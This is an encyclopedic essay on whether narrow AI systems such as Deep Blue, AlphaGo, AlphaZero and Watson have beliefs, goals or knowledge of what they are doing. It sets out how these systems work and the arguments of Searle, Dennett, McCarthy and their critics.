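# Whether narrow AI systems have goals, beliefs or knowledge of their situation

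## Narrow systems and the question of what they know

A narrow AI system is built or trained for a single task, or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Some narrow systems outplay every human at their task, and people disagree about whether they have beliefs, goals or any knowledge of what they are doing. In the spring of 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue was about to begin its second match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Robert Levinson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, said in the university's news release *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist* that IBM had written a terrific program to play chess and that was all, but that "it doesn't know that it's playing chess."

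Levinson's reasons were that Deep Blue had no model of itself as a program and could not explain why it had won if it did. He granted that it belonged somewhere on the scale of intelligence. But he and his student Jeff Wilkinson wanted a program to manage its own computing resources, assess its errors, generalise from past experience and communicate about its progress, and they judged that Deep Blue barely did any of this. Levinson also expected Kasparov to win, but Deep Blue took the match by 3.5 points to 2.5. The result does not refute his remark about knowledge, since a machine can find winning moves without knowing that it is playing chess.

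The philosopher John Searle later made a similar remark about Watson, IBM's quiz machine, while engineers naturally say that the Go program AlphaGo "thought" it was ahead. Whether these ways of talking conflict depends on what "know" and "think" mean, which fact the machine is supposed to know, and how the machines work.

### Three machines

Deep Blue combined search with an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position for one side. The machine tried out its possible moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies and so on, and applied the evaluation function to the positions where it stopped. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose what was best for itself, and played the move with the highest resulting score. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the engineers' own description, reports that the machine had 480 special chess chips and examined an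 average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. A three-minute search went about twelve single moves deep on all lines and much deeper on forcing ones. The evaluation function essentially added up the values of the patterns that the chips recognised in a position. There were roughly 8,000 such patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to the safety of a king, and the team set most of their values by hand. The team also supplied a book of about 4,000 opening positions, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games, and tables that recorded whether each position with five or fewer pieces was lost.

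Deep Blue received very little information during a game. Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine* that the computer stood in a locked room down the hall, while a member of the IBM team sat opposite Kasparov, watched the board, typed in what happened and moved the pieces for the machine. The program had the moves of the game and the time remaining. It also had a setting that Campbell and colleagues call "contempt", a table that raised or lowered the value of a draw depending on the opponent and the state of the match. Its output was a move. Levinson and Wilkinson's criticism was perhaps a little too harsh on one point, because Deep Blue did budget its time. It divided the time left by the number of moves still to make, and it searched for longer when the score of its best move suddenly dropped.

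This method did not work well for Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, the game is so subtle that no scientist managed to find rules of thumb that worked. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, instead used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two main kinds. A policy network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, while a value network takes a position and outputs a single number that estimates how the game will end.

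The team trained the first policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time in positions it had not been trained on. A copy then learned through self-play, playing against earlier versions of itself. Its reward, the number that training pushes upwards, was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every point before the end. After each batch of games, the training procedure made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. The team trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, by adjusting its estimates towards the actual results.

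In a real game AlphaGo used these networks inside a tree search. It ran many simulations, each of which started from the current position and followed a line of moves. The search favoured moves that had scored well so far, and it gave a bonus to moves that the policy network rated as probable and that earlier simulations had seldom tried. When a simulation reached a position *s* at the edge of the tree, the program scored it as

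V(s) = (1 − λ)v(s) + λz

Here v(s) is the value network's estimate, z is the result of a fast playout from *s* to the end of the game, and λ sets their relative weight. The team used λ = 0.5, which weighted the two equally. When time ran out, the program played the move its simulations had visited most often.

AlphaGo's policy network took as input a stack of 48 grids, each 19 by 19 like the board. For each point, the grids encoded whether it held one of the player's own stones, one of the opponent's or none, how many turns ago the stone was played, how many empty points adjoined its group, and other such facts. The value network received one more grid, for the colour to play. The program output a move or a resignation. No grid encoded the opponent's name, the match score or the fact that there was a match.

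AlphaZero, the successor that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, did without human games altogether. It started from random weights and the rules. A single network did both jobs, (p, v) = f(s), where p is the list of move probabilities and v is the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The program played itself, and training adjusted the weights θ to reduce this quantity:

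l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the estimate v fell from the actual result z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards π, the probabilities produced by the tree search, so that the network gradually learns from the search's results. The last term keeps the weights from growing large. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

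The same design also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and *Learning to Play* treats AlphaZero as the first proof that a game program could be both general and strong. But the team trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess cannot play Go, so each copy is a narrow system in the strictest sense. Levinson's own program, Morph, learned chess in a similar way, from lists of legal moves and a partner who revealed only whether it had won or lost, though early versions could beat only the occasional novice. AlphaZero has much of the adaptability that Levinson found lacking in Deep Blue. However, nothing in its design gives it a model of itself as a program, so his reason for saying that Deep Blue did not know it was playing chess applies to AlphaZero too.

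Watson played *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which contestants press a buzzer for the right to respond to clues full of hints and wordplay, and gain or lose the money value of each clue. In a match broadcast in February 2011, it faced Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the two best human players in the show's history to that point. Its question-answering software took in the wording of a clue, searched for candidate answers, and returned the best one with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. A separate set of programs handled strategy. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) lists the four decisions these programs made: how much to stake on a Daily Double (a clue that only the player who finds it may answer, for a wager), how much to stake on the final clue, which square to pick next, and whether to buzz. The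 programs based these decisions on information such as the scores, the remaining clues and Watson's confidence. Watson's developers tuned the decisions over millions of simulated games against statistical models of human contestants, using a simulator that left out the language of the clues entirely.

### Belief, goal, knowledge and aboutness

A belief is a state that takes something to be true and helps guide what its holder does. A woman who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven puts on her coat at ten to eleven. If the timetable has changed, her belief is false, but it still guides what she does. A goal is an outcome that behaviour is directed at, which in her case is being at home. Neither explains much alone, since someone who shared her belief but planned to stay the night would not get ready to leave. Philosophers differ on what more a goal requires, but reliably reaching an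 outcome does not seem to be enough, since hardly anyone thinks that a river is trying to reach the sea.

Knowledge in the ordinary sense is a true belief that is not true by luck. A man who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but he does not know the time. Computer scientists often say that a system "knows" a fact when its internal state guarantees that the fact is true. A machine can clearly know something in this sense even if it is doubtful that it knows it in the ordinary sense.

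Intentionality is the philosophers' term for being about something, and it has no special connection with intending to do things. A belief about Paris has intentionality, while a pebble doesn't because it isn't about anything. A representation, a closely related idea, is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. If hotel guests hand in their keys when they leave, the key rack behind the desk works this way for the hotel, because a clerk who sees a key on its hook can tell a caller that the guest is out. Tree rings match the age of the tree just as dependably, but they aren't a representation for the tree because nothing in it uses the match.

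The obvious candidate for a representation of the board in Deep Blue was the eight-by-eight array of circuits from which each chip generated moves. Campbell and colleagues describe it as effectively a silicon chessboard. Philosophers can agree on that description and still disagree about whether the circuits were about chess in their own right or only because their designers interpreted them that way. An engineer could also point to Deep Blue's table for pawn structure, because somebody had written it. In AlphaGo, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* explains, all the knowledge is implicit in the weights, so researchers face a practical problem before the philosophical one: they have to look inside the network to find out which features of the game it represents.

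None of these definitions mentions consciousness. Philosophers call a state conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. People in dreamless sleep still believe that Paris is in France, and much waking thought also goes unnoticed. The computer scientist Drew McDermott applied this point to chess in a 1997 essay, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* He imagined that grandmasters owe most of their skill to comparing the position in front of them with 10,000 positions they have studied. The right one occurs to them, and we call them insightful because they are unaware of the details. A computer that did the same would seem to lack insight, because we could see it work laboriously through the list. McDermott concluded that if the grandmasters' results count as intelligent, the computer's do too.

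That argument is about intelligence, so someone could accept it and still deny that Deep Blue believed anything. But it removes one reason for the denial, that the machine was unaware of its own calculations, because McDermott supposes that the grandmaster is unaware of his too. Some philosophers still tie belief to consciousness. Searle holds that a state can be about something only if its holder could in principle become conscious of it. Anyone who agrees must ask whether these machines could be conscious before asking what they believe. Philosophers who treat the two questions separately can accept that a machine might have beliefs without any experience.

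### Five questions and four views

"Does it know what it is doing?" runs together several questions about a narrow system:

- Does it represent the task state, meaning the facts inside the task, such as where the pieces stand and whose move it is?
- Does it represent its opponent? AlphaGo's input marked certain stones as the opponent's, which is a long way from representing Lee Sedol, the champion it played in 2016.
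- Does it represent the outcome, that it is winning or that it has won?
- Does it have a goal, and does anything inside it represent that goal?
- Does it represent the wider context, the facts that lie outside the rules of the task? That this is a game is one such fact, and that it is a title match or a test is another.

A person can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to the next. Levinson's remark concerned the wider context, and it is compatible with Deep Blue having recorded the position of every piece correctly. Watson shows how much the answers can differ. In its practice games, it maximised its probability of winning. Tesauro and colleagues report that for the televised match, which ran over two games and in which second place could be worth having, it maximised the probability of coming first plus half the probability of coming second. The new objective suited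 the match, but this doesn't show that anything in Watson represented the match, because a changed formula is enough to explain the difference.

The answers also depend on what belief and knowledge are, and there are four main views. On the first, programs know nothing, because the symbols they handle have meaning only for the people who write and read them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Other philosophers hold that a state is about whatever evolution, learning or design has given it the function of representing. In computer science, belief and knowledge have mathematical definitions that apply to a machine's internal states whether or not the machine has a mind.

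## The view that programs know nothing because their symbols mean nothing to them

John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, held that Deep Blue did not know it was playing chess because it did not know anything. He made the case in "I Married a Computer", a 1999 article in The New York Review of Books about a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had suggested that Deep Blue was really thinking. Searle wrote that Kasparov was looking at a board, trying to find his next move and planning ahead, and no doubt had passing thoughts about earlier matches and what a defeat would mean. He argued that nothing remotely like this happened in Deep Blue. Its programmers used some symbols to stand for the positions of the pieces and others to stand for possible moves, but as far as the computer was concerned, the symbols could have stood for baseball plays, dance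 steps, numbers or nothing at all.

### The Chess Room

Searle supported this with a thought experiment. A man who does not know how to play chess sits in a locked room, and people outside pass him symbols that mean nothing to him. He looks up in a rule book what to do with them, and passes other symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols record chess positions and moves, and the rule book is a chess program, so if its author wrote it well he will win. The people outside say that he understands chess, and Searle thinks they are totally mistaken. The argument runs as follows:

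1. A man who knows no chess could carry out a winning chess program by hand.
2. He would not come to understand chess by doing so.
3. As far as running the program goes, a computer has nothing that the man lacks.
4. So no computer understands chess merely by running the program.

The mathematician Alan Turing had already described such a man in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a set of simple English instructions for a person to follow without needing to know that chess was involved. Nobody could play Deep Blue's games this way, because a person examining one position a minute, day and night, would take about 43,000 years to complete a single three-minute search. But Searle wanted to show that shuffling symbols, however many, does not amount to understanding what they mean, and he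 never supposed that a man could really do the work.

The Chess Room is a variation on Searle's 1980 Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese questions so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle was responding to claims that programs written by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the restaurant stories they answered questions about. He later generalized the argument into three premises. The first is that programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols by shape alone. The second is that minds have contents, since thoughts are about things. The third, which the Chinese Room is meant to support, is that syntax (the rules for handling symbols by shape) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean). He concluded that programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

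Chess is perhaps a weaker example than Chinese. The man in the Chinese Room has no idea that a certain character means a hamburger, and hamburgers are nowhere in his rule book. It is harder to say what the man in the Chess Room lacks, because a knight is whatever moves as knights move, and his rule book has to handle knights correctly. Still, he does not know that he is playing a game, that he has an opponent or that his symbols describe a board, and most people would agree that he does not understand chess.

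### What depends on an observer

Searle thought that the confusion about Deep Blue had a deeper source, a failure to distinguish observer-independent features of the world from observer-relative ones. Mountains, molecules and mass are observer-independent because they would exist whatever anyone thought about them. Money, property, marriage and football games are observer-relative. A piece of paper has its chemistry by itself, but it is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. Searle put the computing done by machines in this second class. When a person adds two and two, the adding really goes on in that person, but a pocket calculator's voltage changes count as addition only because we built the device so that we could read them that way.

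Searle can therefore accept ordinary ways of talking about machines. He called it "perfectly legitimate" to say that a chess machine has more intelligence than Kasparov, if all we mean is that it gets better results. He would presumably also have let an engineer say that AlphaGo thought it was ahead. But he thought it was a mistake to treat such statements as scientific descriptions of the machine.

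Searle said the same about Watson in a 2011 newspaper article, arguing that the machine did not know it had won. Watson's strategy program did receive the scores, but a score inside a computer is another symbol, so on Searle's reasoning it gave Watson no more knowledge of winning than Deep Blue had of chess. Even Schank came to hold a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him in 2015 as saying that Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

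In 2014 Searle extended the claim from knowledge to motives in a review of *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines much cleverer than people might destroy us. Searle wrote that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He concluded that there was no real danger of their rising up against us, because they would need a real malicious motive, which they could not have without consciousness. Hibbard (2014), a computer scientist, quotes the central passages of the review in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* and replies that the danger lies in what the machines do, whether or not they are conscious.

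Hibbard's reply leaves open whether machines have motives, but it seems right about the danger, and Searle's own account of chess supports it. If Searle is right, Deep Blue beat Kasparov without wanting to win. The 2014 claim that only a conscious being can have motives also needs a premise beyond the fact that the man in the room does not know what his symbols mean. Searle did hold that a mental state must be one its owner could become conscious of, but someone could reject that and still accept everything he said about the Chess Room.

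In the same review, Searle compared an artificial brain to an artificial heart, in a passage that New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) reproduces. A computer model of a heart does not pump blood, but an artificial heart does, even without muscle tissue. Searle thought that an artificial brain likewise need not be made of flesh, but that it would have to duplicate the brain's power to cause consciousness, and that running a program did not guarantee this.

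### The systems reply

The most common objection to Searle's argument is that even if the man doesn't understand, the whole system of man, rule book and notes might. Kurzweil made this objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that the man acts as the central processing unit, the part of a computer that carries out instructions, and that the understanding lies in the pattern of the program and the billions of notes. He pointed out that he understands English although none of his neurons do. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, likewise placed the understanding in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. He estimated that a man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of intelligent conversation.

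Searle had answered this objection long before, in a 1982 exchange with Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books. Searle imagined that the man memorises the rule book, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle accepted that a whole can have properties its parts lack, but he argued that the whole system has no more means than the man of attaching meanings to the symbols, and that nobody had begun to explain how it could.

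The computer scientist John McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, liked the version with the memorised rules. He observed that computers constantly run one program that runs another, and that the man would be doing the same. McCarthy called the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process he was carrying out Man2, and said that only Man2 knows Chinese. If that is possible, the man's ignorance does not show that nothing in his head understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an everyday example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who said that parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most of us could not solve one ourselves.

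McCarthy and Copeland seem to have found a gap in Searle's argument. He needs the principle that if anything understands what goes on inside a man, the man does, and there is no obvious reason to believe it. Without that principle, something other than the man might understand chess, but this gives no reason to think that anything does, so Searle's challenge on that point has not been answered.

Some of the positive reasons that his critics offer are also much weaker for chess than for conversation. The philosopher David Cole argued that if the Chinese Room answered questions such as "What did you have for breakfast?", its answers would express the memories and attitudes of somebody other than the man, which would be evidence of a second mind. Chess moves express hardly any memories or attitudes. Moravec suggested that a system able to attribute beliefs to other things could also attribute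 them to itself, and that its thoughts would then no longer depend on outside observers. Deep Blue had no model of itself to which it could attribute beliefs, so Moravec's account gives no reason to think that it had thoughts in its own right.

Other critics distrust the intuition that the man's ignorance settles the matter. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone waving a magnet about in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker added that the waves are too slow to see, and that Searle had similarly slowed the computation down until we no longer recognised it as understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin did not think speed mattered in this way, because the existence of creatures that thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we understand nothing. The magnet example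 is a good reason not to treat the intuition as proof, but Searle's critics still have to say what in the computation would amount to understanding.

### Are the premises true?

Dennett also attacked the general argument about syntax and semantics. In a 1995 letter to The New York Review of Books, he said he had shown in 1987 why all three premises are false "when given the interpretation they need for the argument to go through". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his earlier work argued that a program on a shelf is purely formal, but it cannot even add two numbers, and nobody thinks it has a mind. A running program, he argued, is a physical process with causes and effects, so it is no longer purely formal. The philosopher David Chalmers made the same point with a parody: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following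 a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

Dennett also objected to the other premises. He could agree that people have thoughts about things, but he denied that any human or machine has contents in the intrinsic sense Searle needs, since he held that we attribute beliefs to predict behaviour. And he thought the premise about syntax confused the claim that syntax cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce consciousness of meaning. Searle replied that he had reread the 1987 chapter and found no serious attack on his premises. He said that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously, and that Dennett was assuming that anything that behaves as if it had a mind must have one.

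Dennett and Chalmers have the better argument on the premise about programs. Searle can still argue, as he did, that a running program has the wrong kind of causal powers. A computer simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza, and he thought that a simulation of thinking would no more produce thought. Dennett answered that a computer running an oil refinery really does control the refinery. Deep Blue's moves were more like that than like simulated digestion, because Kasparov had to answer them. But the example of the man in the room doesn't settle which causal powers a mind needs, because his ignorance was supposed to show something about a program's form.

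### Could the symbols stand for dance steps?

Searle's remark about dance steps suggests that Deep Blue's symbols stood for chess only because we chose to read them that way. He made a similar point in *Scientific American* in 1990, where he imagined the man in the Chinese Room deciding to read his symbols as chess moves while an onlooker read them as stock-market predictions. He thought the number of possible interpretations was unlimited.

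McCarthy objected that this is false of any text of reasonable length, as codebreakers know. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter, and an English message longer than about 20 letters generally has only one solution. Suppose someone reads a Chinese sentence as a stock-market prediction and takes the character for "dog" to mean IBM. The character must mean IBM when it next appears, and the first sentence will have partly fixed the meanings of the characters around it, so the reading soon fails. One can always invent a language in which the conversation is about shares, but its description will almost certainly be as long as the conversation and will grow with it. McCarthy thought the same was true of a machine's internal states. If one set of beliefs and goals explains a large and varied range of behaviour, the chance of finding a substantially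 different set that explains it equally well is about as small as the chance of all the air in a room collecting at one end.

This rules out interpreting Deep Blue's symbols as describing ordinary dancing. A waltz does not have 64 places, six kinds of dancer on each side and a rule that ends the dance when one particular dancer cannot escape. A dance that fitted the symbols would have to be a game of chess with people as the pieces.

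But a program's structure cannot fully determine what its symbols mean, because two different activities can share the same structure. In one game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a noughts-and-crosses grid, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal then adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. The game therefore matches noughts and crosses move for move, and a program that plays one perfectly also plays the other perfectly. We could not tell from the program's structure whether its states stand for squares or for numbers.

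We might be able to tell what a machine's symbols mean from how the machine connects to the world. When Kasparov moved a piece, an operator typed the move into Deep Blue, which updated its internal board and computed a reply that the operator played on the real one. If Kasparov had moved differently, the internal board would have changed differently. Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland used this kind of point against Searle's suggestion that the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor. Somebody might match a series of molecular movements to the program's steps after the fact, but the wall would not have responded correctly if a user had typed something else.

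So once we specify both the structure of Deep Blue's states and what caused them, they fit chess much better than dancing. But according to Preston's conference paper on Searle's work, Searle accepted that causal conditions might stop everything from counting as a computer, and still maintained that something is a symbol only if someone treats it as one. Others would give a computer cameras and wheels so that its symbols could connect to real things. Searle replied that the man in the room would just get more symbols, perhaps as digits on a ticker tape, and would not know that they came from a camera. The same reply would apply to the moves typed into Deep Blue.

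The remark about dance steps contains two claims. The first is that no fact about the machine makes its symbols stand for chess, which seems to be false. The second is that the symbols do not mean anything *to* the machine, because it has no grasp of what they stand for. The causal connections do not refute the second claim, but they limit what Searle has proved. His argument concerns what a computer understands merely by running a program, and Deep Blue was a program running on a machine connected to a real chessboard. In his first reply to Searle, the philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that running the right program is not enough for having beliefs, but thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. If Fodor was right, Deep Blue might have known where the rooks were even though Searle's conclusion is true.

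### Networks that learn

In 1999 Searle considered neural networks and thought they made no difference to his argument, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. By this reasoning, the argument also applies to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which learned to play, whereas the best chess programs when he wrote still used rules that people had written. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark thought that networks were still better candidates for understanding than programs like Schank's. Searle could answer that a man with enough paper could do all of AlphaGo's multiplications by hand and learn nothing about Go.

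Searle's point about computational power answers the claim that networks understand because they can compute more. It does not answer the claim that learning gives their states content, because that claim is about their history. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add and that people use them to add. But he thought that a state can come to have genuine content through natural selection or learning. He compared states without the right history to counterfeit money, which may be identical to real money and still be worthless. Two copies of AlphaZero's chess network could have identical weights, even if one acquired them by playing millions of games and the other through a freak accident in a factory. They would have the same computational power, but on Dretske's view they might still differ in whether their states are about chess.

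Searle could extend the thought experiment to cover training. The man could play both sides of every game, adjust millions of numbers according to the results and never learn that the numbers had anything to do with chess. But that would again show only that the man had not understood. Someone who thinks learning gives symbols their meaning would reply that the states with the right history belong to the network, not the man.

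Even if the argument is sound, it applies to all programs, not just narrow ones. Schank's programs, Searle's first target, could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, but Searle meant his conclusion to hold for any program, however well it conversed. It would therefore cover a language model that can discuss chess, cooking and its own training. Making a system more general would only give the man in Searle's room a longer rule book. Levinson's complaint that Deep Blue had no model of itself is different, because an engineer could try to add one, while for Searle such a model would be more symbols. Searle's argument also implies that Deep Blue knew neither where its rooks were nor that it was playing the world champion. Anyone who thinks it knew the first but not the second needs another account of the difference.

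## The view that beliefs and goals are whatever best predicts behaviour

By Daniel Dennett's test of successful prediction, there is good reason to say that Deep Blue knew where its rooks were, but hardly any to say that it knew Kasparov was the world champion. Kasparov had to suppose that it knew where its rooks were to have any idea what it might do next. He would have gained almost nothing by also supposing that it knew about his title.

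### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) introduced this idea in *Intentional Systems* by asking how someone might predict a chess computer's next move. One way, which he called the physical stance, is to work out what the computer's parts will do from their physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could trace the electricity through the machine until it printed a move, but Dennett thought this would be a pointless and herculean labour. We mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that a flooded computer won't work.

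From the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume the machine will work as its makers intended. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Someone with a copy of a chess program could follow its instructions by hand and get the same move. But Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

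That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the program is well designed for winning and asks what the most rational move would be, given its goals, the rules of chess and its information about the position, including any misinformation. Dennett thought that this was a person's best hope of beating a good program, and that the opponent could do it without deciding whether the computer really had beliefs. We could call them beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots", and our predictions would be the same.

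Here is an example. A program has the white pieces and it is White's turn. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b2, a knight on a1 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. (The letters name the columns from White's left, and the numbers name the rows from White's side.) White has 20 legal moves:

- The rook can move along its row to b1, c1, d1 or f1, or take the knight on a1.
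- The rook can move up its column to e2, e3, e4, e5, e6, e7 or e8.
- The king can move to f1 or h1.
- Each of the three pawns can move forward one square or two.

Suppose the program wants to win and sees the board correctly. White is far behind, with a rook against a queen and a knight, so a quiet move will probably lose. Taking the knight is even worse, because Black's queen would take the rook and give checkmate. But moving the rook to e8 is checkmate for White, because the rook attacks the black king along the back row, the king's own pawns block its escape, and no black piece can take the rook or get in the way. We can therefore predict that the program will make this move, even though we know nothing about its code.

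The prediction depends on the goal. If the program only wanted to capture as much as possible on its next move, we would expect it to take the knight. The prediction also depends on what the program believes, which may differ from the facts. Suppose Black's pawn was really on h6, but the operator had mistyped an earlier move, so the machine's record still had it on h7. We should still expect the rook to go to e8, even though the black king could now escape to h7. The natural explanation of this blunder is that the program thought the pawn was on h7.

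In most positions, the move is harder to predict. Dennett later estimated that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three or four in a typical position. Deep Blue's moves were harder still to predict, because an onlooker trying to find the best move will often choose the wrong one if the machine is the better player. Most spectators in 1997 could not have said which move Deep Blue would play, but they could still make the useful prediction that it would not give away its queen for nothing, without knowing anything about its 480 chips.

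### The queen that came out early

Programmers also talk about each other's programs in this way. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes Dennett's recollection of hearing the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The designer added that you could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, so the remark helped to predict the program's play. But none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

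Suppose that a chess program's evaluation function adds a point for every square that its pieces attack. A queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece, so moves that bring it out will tend to score well. The program will behave as if it had a rule about bringing out its queen, although its code contains only a rule about counting squares.

The example shows that we can't refute a claim about what a program thinks just by failing to find the thought written in its code. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) draws a comparison with birds' wings, which follow the principles of aerodynamics although those principles are not written anywhere in the bird. Dennett was arguing against Fodor, who thought that beliefs were real only if the patterns we see in behaviour matched structures in the brain.

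However, some beliefs may still match something inside the program. It could not have moved its queen without some record of where the queen was, and its designer could have pointed to that record. Someone who agrees with Fodor could say that the program literally believed its queen was on d1, and that "it thinks it should get its queen out early" only loosely described a habit. Both statements pass Dennett's test, because both help us predict the program's moves.

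### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy applied this way of talking to much simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the attribution expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand how the machine is built, explain or predict what it does, or repair or improve it.

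McCarthy thought that attributing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but not very useful. His thermostat turned the heat on when the temperature fell a degree below the setting, turned it off when the temperature rose a degree above, and otherwise left it alone. He gave it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat was on. He admitted that people can understand a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and said he was partly trying to provoke those who thought such talk was sloppy.

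McCarthy also stated the idea formally, using B(s, p) to mean that a machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. For the thermostat, we can define B by listing the three sentences and the state that goes with each. He doubted that anyone could write a single formula that would define belief for every machine in every environment, so he proposed standards for judging a candidate B as a whole. The machine's beliefs should include the obvious consequences of its other beliefs and be fairly consistent. New beliefs should come from observation, messages or reasoning. As far as possible, the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. A machine then believes p in state s if B(s, p) is true for every reasonably good B.

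McCarthy's last standard was economy. Suppose that B₂ attributes every belief that B₁ does and some others as well:

∀s ∀p (B₁(s, p) → B₂(s, p)), but not the other way round.

If B₁ explains the machine's outputs and changes of state just as well, we should prefer B₁. Stones therefore have no beliefs, because we can explain their behaviour without any. Complexity alone doesn't justify attributing beliefs. McCarthy remarked that it is hard to attribute beliefs to a car, though cars are more complex than thermostats.

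McCarthy's standard also supports Levinson's remark that Deep Blue didn't know it was playing chess. Adding "I am playing chess" to a list of Deep Blue's beliefs about the position explains no extra moves, so by that standard we should leave it out. By contrast, Kasparov's belief that he was playing chess helps to explain why he came to New York, why he shook hands with his opponent's operator and what he talked about afterwards.

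McCarthy's own heating system shows how such talk can be useful. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. The controller didn't know it had failed, and McCarthy pointed out that a better system would. He could use each of these descriptions to decide where to look for the fault. He thought the same approach would help people repair large computer systems written by others, and that it would be most useful when we know very little about how a machine works.

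### Does this make belief too cheap?

Searle thought it ridiculous to say that a thermostat has beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, and Searle admired his courage. A serious objection is that if we can attribute beliefs to anything whose behaviour they would fit, then saying that Deep Blue had beliefs tells us very little about it.

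Dennett (1981) raised this objection himself in *True Believers*, with a more extreme example than a thermostat. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay there. But we already knew that it would, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The intentional stance does not help us predict what a lectern does, whereas it is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers do.

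This reply seems to make belief depend on our ignorance. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that we might be equally simple to a clever enough Martian. If Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone, it might seem that he would have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. The stockbroker could have ordered the same 500 shares of General Motors with countless other movements and sounds, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it successfully predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

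In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to say more exactly what makes such a pattern real. We can always describe a grid of 900 black or white dots by listing the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black squares with a few stray marks, we can describe the grid in fewer bits by giving a rule for the squares and listing the exceptions. Dennett said that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

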